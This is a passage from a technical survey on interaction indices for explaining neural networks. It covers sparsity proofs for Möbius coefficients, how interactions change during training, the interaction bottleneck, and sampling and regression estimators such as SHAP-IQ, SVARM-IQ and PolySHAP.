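Limiting the order of interactions does not by itself keep their number small. With 60 players, a game with no interactions above order three can still have 36,050 non-zero Möbius coefficients, too many to read as an explanation. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to prove that trained networks have only a few strong coefficients, and has tracked these coefficients through training. Its papers supply most of the direct evidence on both sparsity and how the coefficients change during training.

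### From average worths to a count

In their sparsity proof, Ren and colleagues subtract the output for the fully masked input from every worth, so that v(∅) = 0. They write ū(m) for the average worth of all coalitions with m players and make three assumptions.

- Order cap: no group with more than M players has a non-zero Möbius coefficient.
- Monotonicity: ū(m) never falls as m grows, so on average the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
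- Slow decline: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some constant p. Halving the number of visible players therefore divides the average worth by at most 2^p.

The proof assumes that interactions are low-order and concerns how many of the permitted coefficients are strong. Ren and colleagues cap the order because they expect training to produce few high-order interactions. An AND of 100 words, for example, would switch off if any one of them were missing, and they consider such a pattern overfitted and rare. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, repeats the condition with the same justification.

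For smooth functions, the cap follows from a stronger condition, that the network's derivatives above order M are all zero. The coefficient a(S) is the sum of the terms in the Taylor series around the baseline that contain every member of S and no other player. Each of these terms has at least |S| factors, so a(S) is zero when S has more than M members. Many networks are piecewise linear, however. Their higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, but their kinks can produce interactions of any order, so Ren and colleagues use finite differences instead of derivatives.

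The proof works with one total per order. Let A(k) be the sum of all Möbius coefficients of order k. A random coalition of m players contains a given group of k players with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] · A(k)

In the running example, the totals are 6 for single players, 7 for pairs and −1 for the triple. Coalitions of one, two and three players have average worths of 2, 6.33 and 12, the second of which is (2/3) · 6 + (1/3) · 7. Monotonicity holds, and so does slow decline with p = 1.66.

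Monotonicity and slow decline keep every average between 0 and m^p · ū(1). Under the order cap there are only M totals, and the averages for the M + 1 largest coalition sizes determine them. Bounds on the averages therefore give bounds on the totals, which Ren and colleagues express as roughly n^(p+δ) · ū(1). The bound on the correction δ depends on a weighted sum of the leading parts of the totals. The proof shows that this sum is not zero, but it could be very small, which would make the bound loose.

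To get from a total to a count, Ren and colleagues define a cancellation factor η(k), the total A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same coefficients. It is 1 or −1 if all coefficients of order k have the same sign, and near 0 if the positive and negative ones offset each other. The number of coefficients of order k that are at least τ in size is then at most

|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

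### Why averages cannot settle the matter

By the definition of η(k), this bound equals the sum of the absolute values divided by τ, and that quotient limits the count for any list of numbers. The assumptions about the network restrict A(k) but not η(k).

Suppose that each of 100 players adds 1 to the worth, and that half of the 4,950 pairs have an effect of +1 and the other half −1. The pair effects cancel in the average over coalitions of any given size, so ū(m) = m. The game has no effects above order two, its average worth rises with m, and slow decline holds with p = 1, so it meets all three assumptions. Yet all 5,050 of its coefficients are equally strong. The game has few coefficients compared with 2^100, but only because of the order cap.

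Ren and colleagues treat near-cancellation as a separate case and point out that the bound stays well below the number of possible groups unless η(k) is exponentially small. In the example, η(2) is zero, so the bound for pairs is infinite. The assumptions concern a few averages, and the 2^n coefficients of a game with n players can vary widely without changing them. We therefore have to measure whether a real network has few strong coefficients.

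### Ten words in three language models

Ren and colleagues counted the strong coefficients for 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with ten words of each sentence as players. They called a coefficient strong if it exceeded 5% of the largest one in the same game. The table shows the average count per sentence, out of 1,024 possible coefficients.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
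|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Strong coefficients | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Upper bound from the proof | 198 | 293 | 184 |
| Strong coefficients where monotonicity fails | 43 | 80 | 66 |

The exponent p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. A small network trained on tabular data about television news gave a similar result, with 54 strong coefficients and a bound of 229 at a threshold of 10%.

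These games are sparse, whereas more than half of the coefficients would pass the same threshold if the 1,024 worths were unrelated random numbers. Sentences that violate monotonicity have more strong coefficients but are still sparse, so sparsity does not require monotonicity. The number of strong coefficients also varies widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B, almost twice the mean.

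We need all the coefficients to calculate η(k), so we cannot use the bound to predict the count for a network we have not already analysed. The order cap had almost no effect in this test because Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which excludes only the group of all ten words. They did find separately that high-order coefficients were usually close to zero.

### Networks that are not sparse

Ren and colleagues also list cases in which sparsity fails. It fails when the output contains random noise, because the errors add up in the coefficients of large groups. It also fails when the output depends only on whether the number of visible players is odd or even, and when a task needs every input, such as deciding whether a binary string contains an odd number of 1s. They regard such tasks as untypical of classification.

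Large ORs are harder to dismiss, because a network might recognise the sky from any one of many blue patches, which gives every nonempty subset of those patches a nonzero Möbius coefficient. Ren and colleagues suggest treating the OR as a single concept and removing it before computing the other interactions. This is reasonable if we know which players belong to the OR, and the idea led the group to add OR terms to its later models.

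Their remaining case is a periodic output such as sin(Σ x_i). If every x_i equals c and the baseline is 0, the coefficient of a group of k players is the imaginary part of (e^{ic} − 1)^k, so its size is at most (2 sin(c/2))^k. If c is below π/3, this bound shrinks as the group grows, and the high-order coefficients fade as they do for other smooth functions. The coefficients can keep growing with group size only if a single player moves the sum by more than a sixth of a cycle.

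### Fitting ANDs and ORs together

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, extend the approach to larger and newer networks. They write a game as a sum of the AND and OR terms introduced earlier:

h(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} I_and(S) + Σ_{S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_or(S)

With ten players there are about 2,000 candidate terms but only 1,024 worths, so the worths do not determine the effects uniquely. Zhang and colleagues choose the effects with the smallest sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), subject to |h(T) − v(T)| ≤ ε for every coalition T. The tolerance ε is 2% of the average difference between the full output and the fully masked output.

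L1 fits tend to produce short descriptions. Writing an OR of three players with AND terms takes seven coefficients whose absolute values add up to 7. A single OR term with coefficient 1 represents the same function, so the fit uses that instead.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to four image classifiers, a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families with up to about 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient effects, meaning those larger than ε, ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks and did not change systematically with model size. When they kept only the 100 largest effects and added a constant, the AND-OR model reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

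### How much the fit contributes

Some of this sparsity comes from the method. An L1 fit like this always has a solution with no more non-zero terms than there are worths, so it can set about half of the 2,000 candidates to zero even for a random game. That would still leave about 1,000 terms, far more than 79, so some of the sparsity must come from the networks.

The tolerance matters more for the high orders. Suppose a game contains the parity function of all ten players, multiplied by 0.02 of the full output. This term changes every worth by only 2% of the full output, so the fit may leave it out. Its Möbius coefficient for the group of ten, however, is about 20 times the full output. We lose nothing by ignoring the term if we only want to predict the outputs to within 2%, but a short list of coefficients after such a fit does not mean that the original game had a short list.

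Zhang and colleagues fitted the effects to the same coalitions they tested them on, so the R² of 0.997 measures compression. It also doesn't show whether the close fit comes from sparsity or from low order. With ten players, there are 55 groups of one or two players and 175 groups of up to three. A hundred well-chosen terms could match the outputs this well because the game is nearly a sum of the effects of small groups, even if those effects aren't especially sparse. Fitting all pairs, or all triples, to the same games would show how much selecting the terms adds.

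### Who the players are

The choice of players also makes these games simpler than the original tasks. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and used the ten with the highest average activation as players. The other 15 blocks stayed visible in every coalition, so even with the empty coalition the network received most of the image, though not its most active parts.

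For text, they chose about ten meaningful words or phrases by hand and left the rest of the prompt in place. Keeping the rest in place lowers the measured order, as it did for the selected autoencoder features. Grouping words lowers it further, because interactions between the words of one phrase are counted as part of a single player's effect.

A full table takes so much computation that the experiments had to use small games. But a bound that grows like a power of n is most informative for large n, because the total grows like 2^n. With ten players, n² is 100 and 2^n is 1,024, so the experiments hardly test how the count grows.

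### A bound without an order cap

Zhang and colleagues no longer assume a maximum order. They keep monotonicity and add a smoothness criterion, under which the average worth may not bend sharply as the number of visible players grows:

|ū(m + 2) − 2ū(m + 1) + ū(m)| ≤ C/n

The averages are scaled so that the full output is below 1. For a given curve of averages, Zhang and colleagues look for the AND and OR totals for each order that reproduce the curve within ε and have the smallest sum of absolute values. If this smallest sum is L, there are at most L/(ηε) salient effects, where η is a cancellation factor for all orders combined.

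They estimated L by simulation. For each setting of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random curves that met both criteria and took the 95th percentile of L. They measured the distribution of η instead of deriving it. The mean η was 0.376 for the language models and 0.247 for the image classifiers, and η was above 0.1 for 96.6% and 86.9% of the inputs, respectively.

These measurements are better evidence for sparsity than the theorem is. The game with 100 players and 4,950 mixed pair effects satisfies both new criteria, because its average worth lies on a straight line, but its η is only 100/5,050, or about 0.02 (counting AND effects alone). Effects in real networks evidently cancel much less than they do in this game. Even so, the bound is loose: with L = 1 and ε = 0.02, it allows 133 salient effects when η = 0.376 and 500 when η = 0.1.

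Later summaries of the theory sometimes omit the cancellation factor. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, state the earlier result as a bound proportional to n^ξ/τ, with ξ between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice. A reader who sees only this version could think the proof requires nothing more than stable outputs on masked inputs.

### The same interactions in other inputs and networks

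If interactions are real patterns that a network has learned, we would expect them to recur in other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 photographs of faces with glasses, with nine parts of the face as players, and on 100 three-dimensional motorbikes, with nine parts of the motorbike as players. For each dataset, they listed the 100 effects that were salient most often. On average, the list covered 83.0% of the salient effects in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

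These results confirm that salient effects are low-order more clearly than they confirm that the same patterns recur across faces. Nine players have only nine single-player effects and 36 pairwise effects, so a list of 100 has room for all of them in both their AND and OR versions. If most salient effects involve one or two players, the list will cover most of them even when different faces rely on quite different pairs.

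Zhang and colleagues also compared two pairs of language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on the same prompts and the same predicted word. The models most often shared effects of single players and of pairs of players. Zhang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, because so few effects of those orders were salient.

### Two phases of training

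In their training study, Ren and colleagues computed AND and OR effects repeatedly while networks learned to classify images, film reviews and three-dimensional shapes. The worth of a coalition was the log odds of the correct class. At each stage, they added up the salient effects of each order and divided by the average over orders, so that growth in the outputs during training would not affect the comparison.

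Before training, middle-order effects were the strongest. In the first phase, middle- and high-order effects shrank almost to zero while low-order effects grew. In the second phase, the networks acquired effects of gradually higher order. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for VGG-16, an image classifier, over 256 passes through its training images. After eight passes, single players and pairs had most of the strength.

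Before training, interaction strength peaks at middle orders, as we would expect if the network's outputs had no structure. In a ten-player game where each group has an unrelated random worth, total strength is greatest at order six, because noise is amplified more at higher orders while the number of groups is largest at order five. In the first phase of training, the network may therefore mainly be replacing erratic responses to masked inputs with orderly ones.

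To explain the second phase, Ren and colleagues model training as a regression that learns the weight of each AND term from the finished network's outputs on all masked versions of one input. They assume that noise disturbs the terms, with a variance of 2^k σ² for a group of k players, and that σ² falls during training. The noise penalizes large weights, and the penalty doubles with each extra player.

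A single AND term shows how this works. A term with k players is active in one of every 2^k coalitions, so the best weight w minimises

2^(−k) (w* − w)² + 2^k σ² w²

where w* is its weight in the finished network. The solution is w = w*/(1 + 4^k σ²). The table gives w as a share of w* as the noise declines.

| Players in the term | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 96% | 100% |
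| 2 | 38% | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 13% |

In the full solution with all terms at once, each weight is a combination of all the weights in the finished network. Ren and colleagues prove that the multipliers in this combination have the same overall size (norm) for any two groups with the same number of players. In their numerical calculations, the multipliers were larger for smaller groups, and the difference shrank as the noise declined. They also found that the theory closely matched the distributions measured in several networks at each stage.

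The match between the predicted and measured distributions is weaker support for the theory than it appears. The final weights come from the finished network, and Ren and colleagues chose σ² at each stage to best fit the measured distribution. The theory therefore only has to predict the path between two known ends, with one adjustable number per stage. Real training also doesn't fit a network to masked copies of one input, and the claim that learning works like a steady decline in noise is an assumption.

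### Which orders generalise

Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half and trained a VGG-16 network on each half to test whether the effects of each order generalise to new data. They counted an effect in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient, with the same sign, in the second. Generalisable effects accounted for more than 70% of the strength of single-player effects, but only 32.75% at order six. Positive effects generalised more often than negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%).

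The comparison between orders needs a baseline for chance agreement. Ten players have ten single effects but 210 groups of six. Suppose each network has eight salient single effects and 20 salient groups of six. If these were picked independently at random, the two networks would agree on about 80% of the single effects and 10% of the groups of six, ignoring signs. Relative to chance, 33% agreement at order six could then be more impressive than the agreement on single effects.

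Noise amplification also lowers the measured agreement for large groups, because small irregular differences between the two networks' outputs are enough to make their high-order coefficients disagree. High-order effects plausibly do generalise less, but these percentages probably exaggerate the difference.

The association with overfitting also has more than one possible explanation. An overfitted network may have learned complicated patterns from individual training images, or it may just respond more erratically to the unnatural inputs that masking creates, which strongly affects high-order coefficients. Ren and colleagues suggest tracking the growth of high-order interactions on individual training examples to decide when to stop training on them. This could be useful under either explanation.

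### Evidence from other groups on the order of learning

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) reached a related conclusion in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They study interactions between tokens in the statistics of a whole body of text, rather than in masking games on a single input. In this setting, a model of order two captures how pairs of tokens occur together.

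They first built generators whose maximum interaction order they could control. In their special transformer, n layers capture interactions of up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so one layer captures interactions of up to two tokens, two layers up to three, and three layers up to five. They trained these generators on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used them to produce artificial copies of the text that contained only interactions up to a given order. Then they trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the real text and tested it on the copies.

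For about 20 passes through the data, the model's loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60, it stopped falling on copies with only low-order interactions but continued to fall on those with higher-order interactions. The steps were clearer in an experiment with artificial sequences built entirely from four-way interactions. The loss of a three-layer generator first levelled off at that of the best pair model, then at that of the best triple model, and the generator finally learned the full structure.

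This supports the claim that networks learn low orders first, but contradicts a simple link between high orders and overfitting. The model kept improving at predicting unseen text because it was learning higher-order interactions. Learning them late is a sign of overfitting only if the data don't contain them.

The training method also affects when networks learn interactions. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) finds that dropout, which switches off random units of a network during training, mainly slows the learning of high-order interactions. If each of k inputs survives with probability 1/2, all of them are present in only one of every 2^k training steps on average, so a five-way effect can rarely contribute. The best dropout rate was high for data without important interactions and lower for data with them. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather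 than the architecture, but this result suggests that the training method is also partly responsible.

### The interaction bottleneck

The "order" in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* is, as noted earlier, the number of other players present around a pair. We can call this number m the context size. For players i and j, the paper averages the discrete derivative over all coalitions T of that size:

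I^(m)(i, j) = average of Δ_ij v(T) over all T ⊆ N∖{i, j} with m players

In the running example, the pair AB scores 4 for m = 0 and 3 for m = 1.

The paper averages the absolute values of these scores over pairs and inputs. For image, text, shape and tabular models, it reports a U-shaped curve, with strong pair effects in very small and very large contexts and weak ones when about half the other players are present. The curve took this shape within ten passes through the training data and kept it until training ended. An earlier version of the work, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), found the same shape in a smaller set of networks.

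If a game has no effects above order two, the score of a pair is the same in every context, so the curve is flat. A U-shaped curve therefore proves that larger groups matter, but groups of three can be enough to produce a pronounced bottleneck. In a game of order three, the average score of a pair changes linearly with the size of the context. If two players complement each other when alone but are redundant in the full input, this average passes through zero in between, and its absolute value is V-shaped.

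The theoretical explanation is that middle contexts are the most varied. There are C(n−2, m) contexts of size m, and this number is largest when m is half of n − 2. The paper assumes that the gradients of the pair effects have an average of zero over contexts, and proves that the strength of learning at context size m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n−2, m)

The square root comes from averaging, since the mean of many independent quantities centred on zero shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. The same applies to the scores themselves. If all worths were unrelated random numbers, the typical score of a pair would be proportional to 1/√C(n−2, m), so the dip would appear even in a game without any structure. The Möbius totals of this random game would be strongest at middle orders, as they are in untrained networks. A network's interactions can therefore be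 strongest at middle group sizes and weakest at middle context sizes at the same time.

The formula also predicts a dip that is much too deep for a realistic number of players. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) measures the same curve with images divided into 14 × 14 patches. For 196 players, the square root at the middle is about 10^28, so the middle contexts would receive practically no learning. The bottleneck paper therefore replaces n with a much smaller effective number of players, arguing that the features of a network are highly redundant. With ten effective players, the formula gives 1 for m = 0, 0.07 for m = 4 and 0.11 for m = 8. The strength hardly recovers for large m, so the formula explains the fall better than the rise.

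The paper also shows that training can change the curve if the loss includes a term based on the difference between the average worth of large coalitions and that of small ones, scaled up in proportion to size. This difference is zero in an additive game with v(∅) = 0. In the running example, with coalitions of three players and one, it is 12 − 3 · 2 = 6, which is the sum of all interaction coefficients. Networks that rely on small contexts generalised better and were harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the input, but they fitted the training data less well. Networks that rely on large contexts did the reverse. These results concern the contexts of pair effects, so they do not show that small groups generalise better than large ones.

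Other researchers have mostly taken the bottleneck as a starting point. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* hypothesises that training a network to fill in hidden parts of images strengthens the middle contexts, because it constantly exposes the network to partly visible images. *MogaNet* (2022) introduces an image network design and reports that the design captures middle contexts better than earlier convolutional networks.

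Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, provide evidence against a universal U-shape. They measured the curve before and after training for networks that predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as players. Before training, pair effects were strongest in small contexts. After training, a network called EGNN had its strongest effects when about 50% to 80% of the atoms were present, the range where the bottleneck should make them weak. They connect this with the fact that functional groups of several atoms determine much of a molecule's behaviour.

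They also found that convolutional image networks, unlike graph networks, seldom moved away from the curve they had before training. If so, the curve's shape in these networks comes mainly from the architecture and the measurement, and has little to do with what is hard to learn. In the graph networks, the way researchers linked the atoms clearly affected the curve. In one molecular task, EGNN linked each atom to its eight nearest neighbours, and its pair effects peaked sharply when nine atoms were present.

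## Estimating interactions by averaging and by regression

When a game has too many coalitions to evaluate them all, we estimate its interaction scores from a sample of m coalitions, where m is the budget. An interaction index is a weighted average of discrete derivatives, so we can estimate it by averaging over the sample. We can also fit a polynomial to the sampled worths and compute the scores from its coefficients. Averaging works for every index and at any budget, but its estimates become very noisy for larger groups of players. Regression is usually more accurate when the budget is well above the number of coefficients.

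### Sampling orders of arrival

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value by drawing some of the n! orders of arrival at random and averaging each player's marginal contributions over them. Each order requires the worths of n + 1 coalitions and gives one contribution per player. In the running example, A's contributions over the six orders have a standard deviation of 1.7, so an average over 25 random orders has a standard error of 0.34.

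The method extends to the Shapley interaction index, which treats the members of a group as one merged player. An order therefore gives information about a group only if the group's members arrive consecutively. In the order B, A, C, the pair AB joins the empty coalition and has a joint effect of 4. The pair AC joins after B and has a joint effect of 12 − 10 − 5 + 2 = −1. The order gives no information about BC, because A arrives between B and C.

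The method therefore requires computing many worths. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) point out in *SHAP-IQ* that one order updates only n − s + 1 groups of size s, and that each update takes 2^s worths. With 30 players, an order updates 29 of the 435 pairs, so each pair is updated on average once every 15 orders, which takes 1,740 worths. Each triple is updated on average once every 145 orders, which takes 32,480 worths. A program that stores worths can avoid about half of the computation for pairs, because neighbouring pairs in an order share some worths.

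For the Shapley-Taylor index, each ordering of the players gives a sample for every group of the top size, namely the group's derivative at the set of players who arrive before its first member. But the program must compute 435 separate derivatives per ordering, so one update per pair again requires up to 1,740 worths.

### Reusing every coalition

Permutation sampling is wasteful because it uses each worth for only a few groups. SHAP-IQ uses each worth for all of them. A discrete derivative is a signed sum of worths, and for a given group S, every coalition T appears in exactly one derivative. We can therefore write the index as a sum over coalitions:

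I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N} (−1)^{|S|−|T∩S|} · w(|T∖S|) · v(T)

Here w(t) is the weight that the index gives to the derivative at a coalition of t players. For the Shapley interaction index, this weight is ½ for every pair in the running example. The worth of AB, which is 10, enters the score of AB with weight +½ and the scores of AC and BC with weight −½. Adding up the weighted worths of all the coalitions for AB gives ½(12 + 10 − 4 − 5 − 4 − 2 + 0) = 3.5, as before.

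If we draw coalitions T₁, …, T_m with probabilities p(T), the estimate is the average of the terms, each divided by its probability:

Î(S) = (1/m) Σ_j (−1)^{|S|−|T_j∩S|} · w(|T_j∖S|) · v(T_j) / p(T_j)

The estimate is unbiased, and the same draws can be used for groups of every size. Fumagalli and colleagues reduce its noise in two ways. They first subtract v(∅) from every worth, because a large v(∅) would otherwise add noise to every score. Among the smallest and largest coalitions, they also evaluate every coalition of a given size when more draws of that size are expected than there are coalitions of that size. For single players, the method gives the same result as Unbiased KernelSHAP, an earlier estimator by Covert and Lee that involves a matrix inversion.

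For the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, the weights that a middle-sized coalition receives across all groups of the top size add up to zero. The sampled coalitions therefore can't change the total of the pair scores. Errors in the individual scores cancel, so the total is correct even if every score is far off, and adding up the scores in an explanation doesn't test their accuracy.

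In tests on 14-word film reviews and on images divided into 14 regions, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling. But when Fumagalli and colleagues combined scores of up to order four into n-Shapley values, the results were more accurate if they left out the sampled part and used only the smallest and largest coalitions, which were fully evaluated. Leaving out the sampled part introduces bias, so it can improve accuracy only if the noise in that part is larger than the bias.

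### How fast the noise grows

Thies and colleagues explain this result with a bound on the variance of the estimator. They assume that each draw first picks a coalition size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. If no worth exceeds 1 in absolute value, the variance of a Shapley interaction score for a group of size s is at most of the order of

- log n / m for single players (s = 1)
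- n^(s−1) / m for larger groups (s ≥ 2)

They also give matching lower bounds, so the growth with n is real and not a weakness of the proof.

The growth comes from dividing by p(T). A pair's derivative at a coalition is computed from the worths with both members present, with only one present and with neither present. Large coalitions rarely lack both members, so the few draws that do receive very large weights. With 30 players, a random coalition of 28 lacks a given pair with probability 1/435.

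The bound leaves out constant factors, but we can calculate them by adding up the squared weights. The table does this for 30 players and worths between −1 and 1, and gives the largest possible standard errors.

| Group size | Groups | Bound without constants | Variance of one draw | Standard error at m = 10,000 | Budget for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.4/m | 8.3 | 0.03 | 3,300 |
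| 2 | 435 | 30/m | 79 | 0.09 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 900/m | 719 | 0.27 | 290,000 |

Each extra player in the group multiplies the number of model runs needed by about nine. Ten thousand runs are enough for useful Shapley values in this game. With the same number of runs, the largest of 435 pair scores could be around 0.27 even if no pair interacts, and triple scores are nearly useless.

The variance also scales with the square of the largest worth, whether or not the worths are related to interactions. This suggests subtracting a good approximation of the game first and averaging only over the remainder. Thies and colleagues tried this on 32 tabular datasets, using decision trees as the approximation. The averaged correction improved the scores of single players, improved those of pairs when the budget was large and the game was small, and often worsened those of larger groups.

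### Stratification

Coalitions of different sizes usually have very different worths, which adds noise to an average that mixes them. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) removes this noise by sorting coalitions into strata. For a group K, each stratum contains all coalitions that include a particular subset W of K, none of the rest of K, and exactly ℓ players from outside K. For example, in a 30-player game with K = {A, B}, a coalition of 12 players that includes A but not B belongs to the stratum with W = {A} and ℓ = 11.

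The estimator records the average worth in each stratum and then combines the averages with the signs of the discrete derivative:

Î(K) = Σ_ℓ C(n−k, ℓ) · w(ℓ) · Σ_{W ⊆ K} (−1)^{k−|W|} · (average worth in stratum W, ℓ)

where k is the number of players in K. Each sampled coalition falls into exactly one stratum of every group, so a single model run again updates every score. The sampling doesn't depend on the index, because the weights w(ℓ) enter only at the end. The same strata can therefore provide Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Banzhaf interaction scores together.

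Suppose 30 players each add 1/30 to a coalition's worth, so no pair interacts. Coalitions in the same stratum have the same size and therefore the same worth, so SVARM-IQ gives every pair a score of exactly 0 once each stratum has one draw. With size-uniform draws and a budget of 10,000, SHAP-IQ's pair scores have a standard error of about 0.056, which is larger than each player's contribution of about 0.033.

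For pairs and the Shapley interaction index, Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most 2/m′ times the sum of the variances within the strata, where m′ is the budget left after some preparatory evaluations. With 30 players, each pair has 108 strata. If the worths in each stratum have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 8.6/m′, about a ninth of the worst case of 79/m for SHAP-IQ. However, the proof requires at least one evaluation in every stratum of every pair, which takes about 47,000 model runs before the sampling starts. In practice they skip this step and treat the average worth of any unsampled stratum as 0, which biases the score. The total number of strata also grows quickly with the order, to about 900,000 for triples among 30 players.

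The experiments are on a smaller scale. For a vision transformer and an image divided into 16 patches, SVARM-IQ used 5,000 model runs (7.6% of all coalitions) and gave scores hardly distinguishable from the exact ones, while the scores from permutation sampling were visibly wrong. In a photo of two Labradors, patches showing different parts of a face, such as the eyes and the mouth, interacted positively, while two patches that both showed eyes interacted negatively. SVARM-IQ was also more accurate than SHAP-IQ for pairs and triples, but for Faith-Shap, regression was more accurate than either.

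### Fitting a polynomial to a sample

Faith-Shap is the best polynomial fit of order k under the weights of the Shapley kernel. To estimate it, we sample coalitions with those weights and fit the polynomial to their values, requiring the prediction for the full coalition to be exact. The regression has one row for each sampled coalition and one column for each group of up to k players. An entry is 1 if the coalition contains the whole group and 0 otherwise.

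With 30 players, the regression has 30 columns at order one, 465 at order two, 4,525 at order three and 31,930 at order four. The fit has no unique solution if the budget is smaller than the number of columns. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) gives the number of operations needed to solve the regression as proportional to mp² + p³, where m is the budget and p is the number of columns. At a budget of 10,000, that is about 2 billion operations at order two and 300 billion at order three. Running the model usually takes much more computation than solving the regression at order two, but not necessarily at order three.

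A budget only slightly above the number of columns is not enough either. In ordinary regression, estimating p coefficients from m rows inflates the error variance by a factor of roughly m/(m − p). With 465 columns, the factor is about 14 at a budget of 500 and 1.1 at a budget of 4,650.

Regression is more accurate than averaging because its noise comes only from the part of the game that the fitted polynomial can't reproduce. If a game has no interactions above order two, regression recovers the coefficients exactly from any sample that determines them, while the averages still have errors that depend on the size of the worths. If there are higher-order interactions, they distort the regression estimate.

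Even with a full table, the order-two fit gives AB a score of 3.5 instead of its Möbius coefficient of 4.

Sampling causes the other distortion. Suppose we leave out one of the six coalitions between the empty and the full one. The order-two polynomial then reproduces the other five exactly, and the score of AB depends on which coalition we left out.

| Missing coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
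|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score of AB | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The six estimates average 3.5, but none equals 3.5. Each estimate of the pair's interaction includes either all of the omitted triple effect of −1 or none of it, so the effect acts as noise even though every worth is exact.

Averaging can be more accurate than regression when higher-order effects are strong. In the SHAP-IQ paper, Fumagalli and colleagues tested both methods on artificial games with 30 players. Each game was a weighted sum of 50 unanimity games whose groups could have any size. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than regression on these games, although regression had been more accurate on the film reviews. The groups contained about 15 players on average, so a polynomial of order two could not represent most of them.

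Regression suits Faith-Shap but not the Shapley interaction index, whose recursive definition does not come from a single fit. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) estimates the index by regression in two ways. The consistent version solves a separate weighted regression for each order in turn and converges to the index as the budget grows. The inconsistent version fits all orders in one regression with the usual Shapley weights, but does not converge to the index. Thies and colleagues describe KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate, but say that fitting its many higher-order terms takes impractically large budgets.

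### Why interaction terms improve Shapley values

Someone who wants only Shapley values can still gain from fitting interactions. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits an additive function to sampled coalitions and reports its coefficients. Interactions in the game stay in the residuals, and in a small sample they don't cancel out, so they add error to the estimates. Adding interaction terms to the regression moves them out of the residuals. If an additive fit leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and a fit with pairs leaves 10%, the error variance of the Shapley values falls to roughly a quarter, as long as the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than the number of terms in the regression.

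PolySHAP turns this into an estimator by fitting a polynomial with terms for the single players and any chosen set of larger groups, then dividing each group's coefficient equally among its members. In the running example, the full order-two fit gives A a coefficient of 4.17 and its two pairs coefficients of 3.5 and −0.5, so A's Shapley value is 4.17 + 3.5/2 − 0.5/2 = 5.67.

This result is exact even though the polynomial does not reproduce the game. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that a fit to all coalitions gives the correct Shapley values whichever groups it includes. A weighted least-squares fit is a projection onto a space of functions, and the Shapley values come from projecting the game onto the additive functions with the correct total. The polynomials with interaction terms form a space that contains these additive functions, so projecting onto the polynomials first and then onto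 the additive functions gives the same point as projecting onto the additive functions directly.

Pelegrina and colleagues, whose k-additive approximation works in a similar way, warned that they could not guarantee it would give the exact Shapley values even after evaluating every coalition. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco later proved that the method converges to the exact values for every k. This convergence requires the Shapley-kernel weights, either in the regression or in how often each coalition is drawn.

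In tests on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, each increase in the polynomial's order made the estimates more accurate whenever the budget was large enough for the extra columns. Including only half of the possible pairs also helped. These tests drew every coalition independently, but with a common change to the sampling, order two is no longer more accurate than order one.

### Sampling each coalition with its complement

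Many estimators draw coalitions in pairs, so that whenever they evaluate S, they also evaluate its complement N∖S. Researchers knew from experience that this paired sampling makes Shapley estimates much more accurate, but not why. The explanation is that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part of a game, which is half the difference between the worths of a coalition and its complement. Grouping the terms of the Shapley formula accordingly gives

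φ_i = Σ_{S ∋ i} [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] · [ v(S) − v(N∖S) ]

For A in the running example, the differences are −1 for {A}, 10 for AB, 2 for AC and 12 for ABC. Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, they sum to 5.67. Evaluating only one coalition of a pair leaves the pair's even part in the estimate, where it only adds noise.

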